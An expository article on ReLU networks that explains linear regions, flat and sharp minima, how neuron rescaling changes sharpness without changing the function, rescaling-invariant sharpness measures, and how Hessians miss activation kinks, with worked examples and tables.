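# Linear regions, sharp minima and generalisation in ReLU networks

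## Background: networks made of linear pieces, and flat and sharp minima

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets these weights so that the function fits a collection of examples. Many networks have only one kind of non-linear component, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. Everything else in a plain ReLU network is linear, so the whole function consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks. Many researchers have studied whether the number and placement of these pieces affect how well a trained network does on new data. They have also studied whether a network does better on new data when training ends at a "flat" minimum, where small changes to the weights barely alter the fit to the training examples, than at a "sharp" one, where small changes make the fit much worse.

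### Neurons, activation boundaries and linear regions

A ReLU neuron takes a vector of inputs x and outputs max(0, w · x + b), where w is its vector of weights and the constant b is its bias. It is on, or active, where w · x + b is positive, and off everywhere else. In *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) trace the ReLU function to a 2000 paper by Hahnloser and colleagues, and its first use in neural networks to Nair and Hinton in 2010. Earlier networks commonly used smooth S-shaped functions, which ReLU replaced partly because experiments with the simpler function gave competitive results.

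A two-layer network puts m neurons side by side in a hidden layer and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by an outgoing weight a:

f(x) = c + a₁ max(0, w₁ · x + b₁) + … + aₘ max(0, wₘ · x + bₘ)

The activation boundary of a neuron is the set of inputs at which it switches between off and on. With one input variable the boundary is a point, with two it is a line, and with more it is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Between boundaries every neuron is either off or computing a linear function, so f is linear there too (strictly "affine", since it may include a constant term). A linear region is a set of inputs on which the network computes one such function.

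Take one input and three neurons:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 2) + 2 max(0, x − 3)

The neurons switch on at x = 0, x = 1 and x = 3, and these points cut the line into four linear regions.

| Inputs | Neurons on | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | first | x | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | first, second | 2 − x | −1 |
| x above 3 | all three | x − 4 | 1 |

The graph runs along the horizontal axis until x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, falls to −1 at x = 3 and then rises again. The slope changes by 1, −2 and 2 at the three kinks, and each change equals the neuron's outgoing weight times the size of its incoming weight. A neuron max(0, x − 1) with an outgoing weight of −2 would make the same middle kink. Replacing the middle neuron with this one is an example of rescaling, which doesn't change the function but can change the sharpness.

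Linear regions also differ from decision regions, which are connected sets of inputs that receive the same predicted label. If the network above labels an input "yes" wherever f(x) is positive, the label changes at 0, 2 and 4, and two of those points lie inside linear regions, not on their boundaries.

Counting regions is harder than the example suggests. The function may not have a kink at a boundary: max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x) has two neurons that switch at x = 1, yet it equals x − 1 everywhere. With more hidden layers, the boundaries of later neurons can bend where they cross those of earlier ones, and different on–off patterns can give the same linear function. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in common use. One of their examples, with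 two inputs and six hidden neurons, has seven regions if every on–off pattern that occurs is counted, five if patterns confined to a line or a point are dropped, four if the function is divided into convex pieces that fit together edge to edge, and three if connected pieces with the same function are merged. They also proved that, under standard assumptions, exact counting is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer. For networks of practical size, experimenters usually have to estimate the number of regions or count them only in a small part of the input space.

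### Training, minima and sharpness

A loss function ℓ measures how far the network's output for an example lies from the correct answer, for instance by the squared difference. The training loss is the average over the n training examples,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for all the weights and biases together. Gradient descent lowers this loss in steps. Each step computes the gradient ∇L(θ), which points in the direction of fastest increase, and moves the weights the opposite way, replacing θ by θ − η∇L(θ). The number η is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples, which is cheaper and adds noise. A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss.

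At a smooth minimum the gradient is zero, so the rise in loss nearby depends on curvature. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, and a small change δ to the weights raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and sharpness usually means the largest eigenvalue. Moving the weights a distance of 0.1 in the direction of greatest curvature adds about 1 to the loss if the sharpness is 200, and about 0.01 if it is 2. Some researchers prefer a finite-radius sharpness, the rise in loss over perturbations of a set size, and others use the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all its eigenvalues.

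The trace of the Hessian and its largest eigenvalue can rank the sharpness of minima differently. The Hessians of trained networks typically have a few large eigenvalues and a broad bulk near zero, according to a review by Huang and Deng (2026), *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. A million eigenvalues of 0.001 add 1,000 to the trace but don't change the largest eigenvalue.

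Sharpness also limits which minima gradient descent can converge to. With step size η, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves the weights farther from it than before. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness is above 20.

### Why generalisation needs an explanation

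A low training loss is useful only if the network also does well on examples outside the training set. The generalisation gap is the error on a test set of such examples minus the error on the training set, or the same difference in loss. Classical learning theory bounds this gap using the flexibility of the whole class of functions that training can select. If the class is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels, then with enough data the two errors will probably be close. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain that modern networks are so flexible that these bounds become vacuous.

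The standard demonstration comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so the network had about 33 weights per image. With the correct labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training set and, without any of the usual measures against overfitting, 85.75% on the test set. When they trained the same network in the same way with random training labels, it again reached 100% on the training set but only 9.78% on the test set, which is no better than guessing.

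Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. Their construction memorises the labels using about n kinks, which are the boundaries between linear regions. It projects the points onto a line, puts one kink just before each point, and sets the slope after each kink so that the function hits that point's label.

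A network with more weights than data tends to have many minima that fit the training set equally well but can perform very differently on new data. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes two networks with the same design and starting weights that both reached 100% training accuracy on photographs of house numbers. One scored 97.1% on the test set and the other 28.2%. The experimenters deliberately made the second network generalise badly by adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a further set of images. Its minimum was also much sharper. Ordinary training avoids such minima, and since both networks have the same training error, the reason must be some other property of the minimum or of the route to it.

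### The flat-minimum idea

In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed searching directly for flat minima to find networks that generalise well. They explained their reasoning at length in *Flat Minima* (1997). They define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays small and every setting of the weights gives almost the same function.

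Hochreiter and Schmidhuber base their argument on minimum description length, the principle that if two models fit the data equally well, the one that takes fewer bits to write down should do better on new data. In this case, the message to be sent is the network's weights. If a weight can vary by 1 in either direction without harm, a few bits are enough to send it. If it can vary only by 0.001, it needs about ten more, because each halving of the tolerance adds one bit. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber draw a box around the solution whose half-width along each axis is the tolerance of that weight. The length of the message is then, up to a constant, minus the sum of the logarithms of the tolerances, so a larger box means a shorter message and therefore a simpler network.

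"Flat Minima" (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced a training method that favours large boxes in weight space within which the error stays nearly constant. In one test, with 200 noisy training points and a lowest achievable error of 9.27%, ten conventionally trained networks had errors 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, compared with 0.00 to 0.25 points for ten networks trained for flatness. The results were encouraging, but the problems were very small (a stock-market test had 24 training examples), and the derivation assumes differentiable activation functions, whereas ReLU is not differentiable at zero.

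The contestable step is the one from a short description to good generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that description length depends on the choice of encoding, and they know of no theorem that links an individual model's simplicity to generalisation in the way that classical theory does for a class of models. Some bounds do apply to individual networks, but they are tight only when the networks that fit the data also compress well under a prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem.

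Flatness became a major topic two decades later, when *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) used it to explain why networks trained with large batches tended to do worse on test data. Large batches are useful because they make it easier to spread training over many processors. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks, five times each, with batches of 256 examples and with batches of 10% of the training set. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a small box around the solution, as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution. This finite-radius measure is closely related to the largest Hessian eigenvalue when the box is small enough.

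| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
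| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Average training accuracy was above 98% throughout. The large-batch networks scored between 0.2 and 5.3 points lower in test accuracy than the small-batch networks and were roughly 9 to 220 times as sharp. The paper calls this difference in test accuracy the "generalization gap", a term that often refers to the gap between training and test error. Keskar and colleagues attributed the pattern to the noise in small-batch gradients, which is enough to knock the weights out of a narrow valley but not out of a wide one. To test this, they began with small batches and switched to large ones. Switching early gave no gain in accuracy and left the solution sharp, while switching later gave good accuracy and a flatter minimum.

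One of their own results fits this explanation less well. When they added shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the images to the training set, the large-batch version of the deep CIFAR-10 network recovered to 90.26% accuracy, level with the small-batch figure of 89.82%. But it was still much sharper, with a sharpness of 469 against about 9 for the small-batch network trained without the extra images.

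Later work suggested that large batches need not lower test accuracy. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributed the lower accuracy of large-batch training to its smaller number of weight updates, and closed the gap by adapting the training schedule. A survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), describes training on the ImageNet photograph collection with batches of up to 8,192 without losing accuracy, after adjusting the step size. These results do not refute a link between sharpness and generalisation, but changing the batch size changes several things at once, so a correlation found by varying it cannot show which of them mattered.

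### Stand-ins for generalisation

Researchers can't measure a network's error on all future data, so they look for quantities that tend to correlate with it and that they can compute from the network and its training set. Sharpness and the number of linear regions are two such quantities. Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats overfitting as an instance of this, with training error as the measure that became a target.

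Whether lowering sharpness improves generalisation depends largely on why the two are correlated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, length will correlate with quality, but selecting for length will make answers longer without making them better. Similarly, some feature of training could produce both flat minima and good test results. Lowering sharpness directly, as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does, would then not improve test results. In other cases, optimising the measure can still maximise the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the goal and the measure as random variables and distinguishes these cases from ones in which pushing the measure to its extreme leaves the goal short of its maximum or drives it to its minimum. Which case applies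 depends on how the discrepancy between goal and measure is distributed, and nobody knows this in advance for sharpness.

Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether the number and placement of linear regions affect generalisation, whether they affect sharpness, and whether sharpness predicts generalisation. Answering yes to the last two would not settle the first, because correlation is not transitive. Networks with fewer regions could have flatter minima, and flatter minima could go with smaller generalisation gaps, while networks with fewer regions still generalised no better. The kind of evidence also matters. A proof covers every network that meets its assumptions, but those assumptions may exclude the networks people use. A correlation across trained networks can show that a measure is useful for prediction, but testing whether regions or sharpness cause anything requires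 changing them deliberately while holding the rest of training as fixed as possible.

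## Proof: the same function at a flat or a sharp minimum

A network's error on new data depends only on the function it computes, but its sharpness also depends on which weights produce that function. In a ReLU network, infinitely many settings of the weights give the same function, and some are far sharper than others. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this fact to prove that most definitions of flatness then in use cannot explain generalisation by themselves.

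### Why ReLU permits rescaling

If α is a positive number, then max(0, αz) = α max(0, z). Mathematicians call this property positive homogeneity. It means that a neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a satisfies

a max(0, w · x + b) = (a/α) max(0, αw · x + αb)

Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by α and dividing the outgoing weight by α therefore leaves the function unchanged. Each hidden neuron can have its own α, so a network with a thousand hidden neurons has a thousand independent ways to change its weights without changing its predictions.

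Rescaling doesn't move the activation boundary either, because w · x + b and αw · x + αb always have the same sign. Every linear region stays where it was and keeps the same affine function. If rescaling changes the sharpness, the number and placement of the linear regions cannot determine it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* that doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's can change sharpness but not the number of decision regions.

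In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) identified the invertible linear changes to a ReLU layer's inputs that can be undone by a linear change to its outputs. The only such changes are permutations of the neurons, positive rescalings and combinations of the two. A permutation only reorders the weights, which doesn't affect the eigenvalues of the Hessian, so of these symmetries only rescaling can change sharpness.

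### One neuron and one data point

Let f(x) = a max(0, wx), with a single training example x = 1, y = 1, and let the loss be half the squared error. As long as w is positive the neuron is on at x = 1, and the loss is

L(a, w) = ½(aw − 1)²

Any two positive weights with aw = 1 fit the example exactly, and all such pairs give the same function, max(0, x). The second derivative of the loss is w² with respect to a and a² with respect to w. The mixed derivative is 2aw − 1, which equals 1 at a minimum. The Hessian there has rows (w², 1) and (1, a²), so its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + w². The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction along the curve aw = 1, where the loss doesn't change, and the other eigenvalue is the sharpness.

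With a = w = 1 the sharpness is 2. With w = 10 and a = 0.1 the function is identical, but the sharpness is 100.01. The larger incoming weight amplifies any change to a. Adding 0.01 to a now raises the output at x = 1 by 0.1 instead of 0.01, so the loss rises 100 times as much.

Rescaling can make this minimum arbitrarily sharp, but it cannot reduce the sharpness below 2, because a² + w² is at least 2aw and aw = 1. This lower limit depends on the function. If the training label were 5 instead of 1, every minimum would have aw = 5 and a sharpness of at least 10.

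### The definitions that rescaling defeats

Dinh and colleagues first measured flatness by the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays within some tolerance, which is their reading of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition. They proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither weight matrix is zero. The proof starts with a small box of weights inside the region. Rescaling every weight setting in the box gives another box with the same losses, which also lies inside the region. If there are n₁ incoming and n₂ outgoing weights, the volume of the new box is α^(n₁ − n₂) times that of the old one. When n₁ and n₂ differ, a suitable α makes the new box as large as desired. When they are equal, the boxes all have the same volume, but infinitely many fit into the region without overlapping. Every such minimum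 is therefore infinitely flat by this measure, so the measure cannot rank them.

Rescaling also affects the finite box of weight tolerances in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's algorithm. For a neuron with 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged. It also doubles the tolerances of the incoming weights and halves those of the outgoing ones, so by their formula the message describing the network becomes 774 bits shorter, although the function is no simpler.

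Rescaling also changes the measures based on the Hessian. Multiplying the incoming weights by α and dividing the outgoing weights by α changes the Hessian from H to DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for each incoming weight and α for each outgoing one. This multiplies a positive diagonal entry of H by either 1/α² or α², so a small enough or large enough α makes it larger than any chosen number. The largest eigenvalue and the trace grow with it. Without changing how well a good network generalises, rescaling can therefore make it sharper than any given network that generalises badly.

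Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling a deeper network can make many of the Hessian's eigenvalues large, so a criterion that requires only most of them to be small also fails. They multiplied the weights of the smallest layer by a large factor and divided those of all the other layers to keep the function the same. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, this can push at least r − n eigenvalues above any chosen number. With a rank of 5,000 and a smallest layer of 1,000 weights, that is at least 4,000 eigenvalues.

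Finite-radius sharpness fails for a different reason. Rescaling can shrink a layer's weights until a perturbation of the permitted size can set them all to zero. The network's output is then constant, so the worst loss within the radius is at least that of the best constant prediction. In the one-neuron example with w = 10 and a = 0.1, a perturbation of size 0.1 can set a to zero, which raises the loss from 0 to 0.5. With a = w = 1, no perturbation of that size raises the loss by more than about 0.011.

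The same construction also defeats the box-based sharpness measure that Keskar and colleagues used in their large-batch experiments. The box's half-width for a weight θᵢ is ε(|θᵢ| + 1). This partly adjusts for the weight's size, but the added 1 lets even a tiny weight move by ε. For small ε, the second one-neuron minimum is still about nine times as sharp as the first by this measure. Keskar and colleagues also used a version that searches only a random subspace of the weights, and Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem with it in an ordinary ReLU network.

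A second argument in the same paper applies to any model. Suppose that the loss has minima at θ = 1 and θ = 10, both with curvature 1. If we write the model in terms of η instead, where θ = e^η, the curvatures become 1 and 100. This argument is easier to answer, because gradient descent on η is a different algorithm from gradient descent on θ, so one could measure flatness in the coordinates that training used. That reply doesn't work against the rescaling argument, where the flat and the sharp minimum are two points in the same weight space.

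### Measures that survive rescaling

The main repairs all multiply curvature by the size of the weights in some way. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness as the largest value of

L(θ + δ) − L(θ), subject to ‖T⁻¹δ‖ ≤ ρ,

where T is a diagonal matrix containing the sizes of the weights, |θ₁|, |θ₂| and so on. A large weight may therefore change by more than a small one. When rescaling multiplies a weight by α, it also multiplies the permitted change by α, so the perturbed networks compute exactly the same functions as before. Adaptive sharpness is therefore invariant to the rescaling of any neuron.

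In the one-neuron example the perturbed weights are a(1 + u) and w(1 + v), with u² + v² at most ρ². The output at x = 1 is (1 + u)(1 + v), which no longer contains a or w, so the two minima have the same adaptive sharpness at every radius. For small ρ, adaptive sharpness is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of

diag(|θ|) H diag(|θ|),

which Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, call the adaptive Hessian. At both minima this matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), so its largest eigenvalue is 2 in both cases.

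In practice the invariance is only approximate, because Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each weight's size for numerical stability. With a constant of 0.01, the two minima score 2.04 and 2.21. Biases scale with the incoming weights, which is a reason to normalise them, but Kwon and colleagues found that normalising them makes the measure depend on shifts in the biases.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, derive their measures from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a network with random noise in its weights. More noise raises the training loss, especially where the curvature is high. Less noise increases another term in the bound, which grows with the size of the weights relative to the noise. Earlier analyses had used the same amount of noise for every weight. Tsuzuku and colleagues instead choose a noise level σ for each weight matrix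 after training, so that each matrix contributes

Hₗσ² + ‖Wₗ‖²/(2λσ²)

Here Hₗ is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries for matrix l, ‖Wₗ‖² is the sum of its squared weights, and λ is a positive constant in the bound. Choosing the best σ for each matrix gives a total proportional to

Σₗ √(‖Wₗ‖² Hₗ)

This is their matrix-normalised sharpness. It is invariant when one whole layer grows and another shrinks to compensate, but not when single neurons do so. For their full measure, normalised sharpness, each weight Wᵢⱼ has noise σᵢσ′ⱼ, the product of a level for its row and a level for its column. For each matrix they compute

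min over σ, σ′ of Σᵢⱼ [hᵢⱼ(σᵢσ′ⱼ)² + Wᵢⱼ²/(2λ(σᵢσ′ⱼ)²)],

where hᵢⱼ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to Wᵢⱼ, and then add up the results. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one row of a matrix and divides one column of the next. The noise levels for that row and column can absorb the change, so the minimum stays the same.

The relative flatness of Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, concerns a single layer:

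κ = Σₛ,ₛ′ ⟨wₛ, wₛ′⟩ Tr(Hₛ,ₛ′)

Here wₛ is the s-th row of the layer's weight matrix, ⟨wₛ, wₛ′⟩ is the scalar product of two rows, and Hₛ,ₛ′ is the part of the Hessian that pairs the weights of one row with those of the other. If the layer has one output, κ is the squared length of its weight vector times the trace of its Hessian. Despite the name, a larger κ means a sharper minimum.

Relative flatness is invariant to rescaling whole layers and to rescaling any neuron except those that feed directly into the chosen layer. Petzka and colleagues remove this exception by first dividing each neuron's output by its spread over the training set, which makes κ invariant to rescaling any neuron.

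The table gives these measures for the one-neuron example and for a two-neuron network that fits the label y = 2 at x = 1. In the last column, rescaling has multiplied the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and divided its outgoing weight by 10.

| Measure | One neuron, a = w = 1 | One neuron, a = 0.1, w = 10 | Two neurons, all weights 1 | Two neurons, first one rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
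| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 | 4 | 102.01 |
| Largest adaptive Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Matrix-normalised sharpness | 2 | 2 | 4 | 20.2 |
| Normalised sharpness (λ = ½) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Relative flatness of output layer, without the correction | 1 | 1 | 4 | 102.01 |

Other proposals include *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019). An approximation can lose an invariance that the exact measure has. Opazo (2026) found this for a version of relative flatness used in training, in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*.

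Petzka and colleagues also explain when relative flatness should be related to generalisation. If a layer multiplies its input features φ by a matrix W, changing the features to φ + Aφ has the same effect as changing the weights to W + WA, so a network that tolerates such changes to its weights also tolerates the matching changes to its features. This helps on new data if the training examples are representative and nearby points in feature space have the same label. When Petzka and colleagues generated artificial data that violated the second condition, the correlation between relative flatness and the generalisation gap disappeared.

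The bound they prove from these conditions is weak in practice. It shrinks with the number of training examples n as n^(−2/(4 + m)), where m is the number of features. With 64 features and 50,000 examples, this factor is about 0.73, so the data hardly tighten the bound.

Each of these measures can take different values for the same function. Consider two ReLU neurons that both have an incoming weight of 1, so the function depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. Outgoing weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same function as 10.5 and −9.5. For the training example x = 1, y = 1, the largest eigenvalue of the adaptive Hessian is 1 in the first case and 401 in the second. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat invariance to rescaling as desirable but not sufficient.

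### What the proof leaves open

Dinh and colleagues proved that very sharp versions of good networks exist, but they did not prove that training finds them. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) gives the usual reply that these counterexamples are artificial and that sharpness and test error are strongly correlated in practice.

A conservation law also gives reason to think that training often avoids extreme rescalings. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, preserves the difference between the sum of each neuron's squared incoming weights and the sum of its squared outgoing weights. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) generalises such laws beyond linear networks, where they were first known.

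In the one-neuron example, gradient flow preserves w² − a². Training that starts from w = 0.2 and a = 0.1 keeps this difference at 0.03 and ends at a minimum with a sharpness of 2.0002, almost the lowest possible. To reach w = 10 and a = 0.1, training would have to start with a difference of 99.99, which requires an initial incoming weight of about 10. Weight decay makes extreme rescalings even less likely because it shrinks the difference during training.

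Large steps can also correct an imbalance. With a step size of η = 0.1, for example, gradient descent cannot settle at the minimum with w = 10 and a = 0.1, because the sharpness there exceeds 2/η. *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (2021) proves this for the closely related problem of approximating a number by the scalar product of two vectors. For almost every starting point, and for step sizes h up to a certain limit, gradient descent converges to a solution where the squared lengths of the two vectors sum to at most 2/h. If h is large enough, the two vectors end up much closer in length than they began, even if training starts near an unbalanced solution.

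Raw sharpness may therefore still be informative for comparing networks that have the same architecture, started from similar weights and were trained in similar ways. It is harder to interpret when the architectures, initialisations or training algorithms differ, because the weights can then have different scales. *Path-conditioned training* (2026), for instance, proposes rescaling ReLU networks before training.

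The proof does not rule out a useful measure that is invariant to rescaling. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) begin with the same one-neuron network and show that rescaling can make a standard PAC-Bayes bound arbitrarily loose without changing the function. They replace the part of the bound that depends on scale with its lowest value over all rescalings, or with an invariant version, and prove that the resulting bounds are never looser than the original. In their experiments, choosing the best rescaling typically halved the bound, and some bounds that had been too loose to constrain the error became informative.

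### Activation functions without this symmetry

Rescaling works because ReLU is positively homogeneous. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) classifies common activation functions by their symmetries and finds that ReLU has this rescaling symmetry but GELU, a smooth alternative, does not. GELU outputs zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Multiplying the incoming weights of a GELU neuron by α and dividing the outgoing weight by α replaces zΦ(z) with zΦ(αz). As α grows, this approaches max(0, z), and as α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the straight line z/2. The scale of the incoming weights therefore affects the function a GELU network computes, because it determines how abruptly each neuron's output bends.

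*Flat oceans* (2026) confirms the difference in trained networks. Rescaling neurons by factors of e (about 2.718) and 1/e did not change the outputs of networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU, a variant that keeps a small slope for negative inputs. It did change the outputs of GELU networks.

Rescaling can thus make a ReLU neuron arbitrarily sharp without changing its function, but it cannot do this to a GELU neuron. Even so, GELU networks that compute the same function can also differ in sharpness. Two GELU neurons, each with an incoming weight of 1, together compute the same function with outgoing weights of 0.5 and 0.5 as with 10.5 and −9.5. If they fit a single training example at x = 1 exactly, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is about 2 with the first pair of outgoing weights and about 237 with the second.

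## Proof: what curvature at a point misses when the network has kinks

Sharpness is usually measured by the Hessian of the loss at a single setting of the weights. A ReLU network's output has kinks as a function of its weights as well as its inputs, and the Hessian does not reflect a kink even a short distance away. Training can therefore end where the curvature is zero, even though a small change in the weights would make the loss much worse.

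### The two parts of the Hessian

Take half the squared error as the loss, and let rᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ be the error on training example i. Differentiating the training loss twice with respect to the weights gives

H = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + (1/n) Σ rᵢ ∇²f(xᵢ)

The first sum is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues. It uses only first derivatives of the output, and it equals the Hessian of the loss when the network is replaced by its linear approximation at the current weights. The second sum multiplies the second derivatives of the output by the errors, and its eigenvalues can have either sign. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*, call this second sum the nonlinear modeling error matrix.

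At a perfect fit every rᵢ is zero, so the second sum vanishes. For the earlier one-neuron network, f(x) = a max(0, wx) with x = 1 and y = 1, the Gauss-Newton matrix has rows (w², aw) and (aw, a²), and the second sum has rows (0, aw − 1) and (aw − 1, 0). When aw = 1, only the Gauss-Newton matrix remains. Many analyses and training algorithms drop the second sum for this reason. Dauphin and colleagues object that it is far from negligible during training, when the errors are still large, and that it is the only part of the Hessian that describes how the network's response to its weights changes.

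In a plain ReLU network, much of the second part is zero even when the errors are not. Suppose that no neuron switches on or off for any training example. Leaving out the biases, a network with two hidden layers then computes

f(x) = v D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ x

for each example, where W₁, W₂ and v hold the weights of the three layers, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each one that is off. This product is linear in W₁ if the other weights stay fixed, and the same is true of W₂ and v. The second derivative of the output with respect to two weights in the same layer is therefore zero, and only pairs from different layers contribute. For a network with one hidden layer, *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) shows that weights belonging to different neurons don't interact either. Since the diagonal of the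 second part is zero, the trace of the Hessian equals the trace of the Gauss-Newton matrix, whether or not the network fits the data.

### Cells in weight space

For a fixed training set, a cell is a set of weight settings that share the same on–off states for all neurons and all examples. At a wall between cells, some neuron's input is zero for some example. Linear regions, by contrast, divide the space of inputs for fixed weights. The two are closely related because the weights cross a wall when an activation boundary passes over a training point.

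In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, the wall for neuron i and example j is the hyperplane wᵢ · xⱼ = 0. Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023) count the cells for such networks in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*. They also count them for networks with biases and one input variable, where n distinct training points and m hidden neurons give (2n)ᵐ cells, so ten points and three neurons give 8,000. In deeper networks the walls can curve, because the input to a later neuron depends on products of weights.

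The walls have no volume, so a random setting of the weights almost certainly lies inside a cell, where the Hessian exists. The gradient changes smoothly within a cell, but *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) points out that an arbitrarily small step across a wall can change it by a fixed amount. Standard arguments that use a bound on the Hessian to limit how fast the gradient changes therefore fail for the weight space as a whole.

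A single neuron is enough to show what the Hessian misses. Let its outgoing weight be fixed at 10, and let the only training example have input 1 and target 0:

f = 10 max(0, w), L = ½f²

At w = −0.01 the neuron is off, and the loss, its gradient and its Hessian are all zero. Increasing w by 0.11, to 0.1, switches the neuron on and raises the output to 1 and the loss to 0.5. The Hessian is also zero at w = −1, but there the same increase leaves the loss at zero. The curvature is 0 below the wall at w = 0 and 100 above it, so the second derivative doesn't exist at the wall. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) gives the same example with an outgoing weight of 1 and one-sided curvatures of 0 and 1.

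The Hessian can also overestimate the rise in loss. If the target is 0.1 and training ends at w = 0.01, the fit is perfect and the curvature is 100. The quadratic approximation then predicts that moving w by −0.11 will raise the loss to 0.605. But the neuron switches off when w reaches 0, and the loss stays at 0.005 for the rest of the move.

With many training points, some are usually close to a boundary between linear regions, and the errors from crossing these boundaries add up. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, calculates their average effect. Suppose that a step in weight space changes a neuron's input by a small amount δ, and that p is the density of this input at zero across the training points. A fraction of about pδ of the points cross the kink, and for these the linear prediction of the neuron's output is wrong by δ/2 on average. The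 average error over all points is therefore about ½pδ², which is of the same order in δ as an ordinary curvature term, although the second derivative of ReLU is zero almost everywhere. If the neuron's inputs follow a standard normal distribution, p is about 0.4, and a step of δ = 0.1 gives an average error of about 0.002.

This is one way the placement of linear regions can affect the loss landscape, since p is larger when activation boundaries pass through dense parts of the data. The effect on the loss also depends on the network's errors at the boundaries, so it can be positive or negative. At a perfect fit this second-order effect disappears, and the remaining effect of the crossings shrinks as δ³.

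Itin tested the calculation on a small ReLU network trained to imitate another. Along the path of SGD, the crossings reduced the curvature in the direction of each step by 2.127%, close to the calculated 2.131%. In residual networks trained to classify photographs, the reduction was 3.3 to 5.6 times as large. These corrections are modest, but they apply only to the steps SGD took. Larger perturbations, or perturbations in other directions, could cross more walls.

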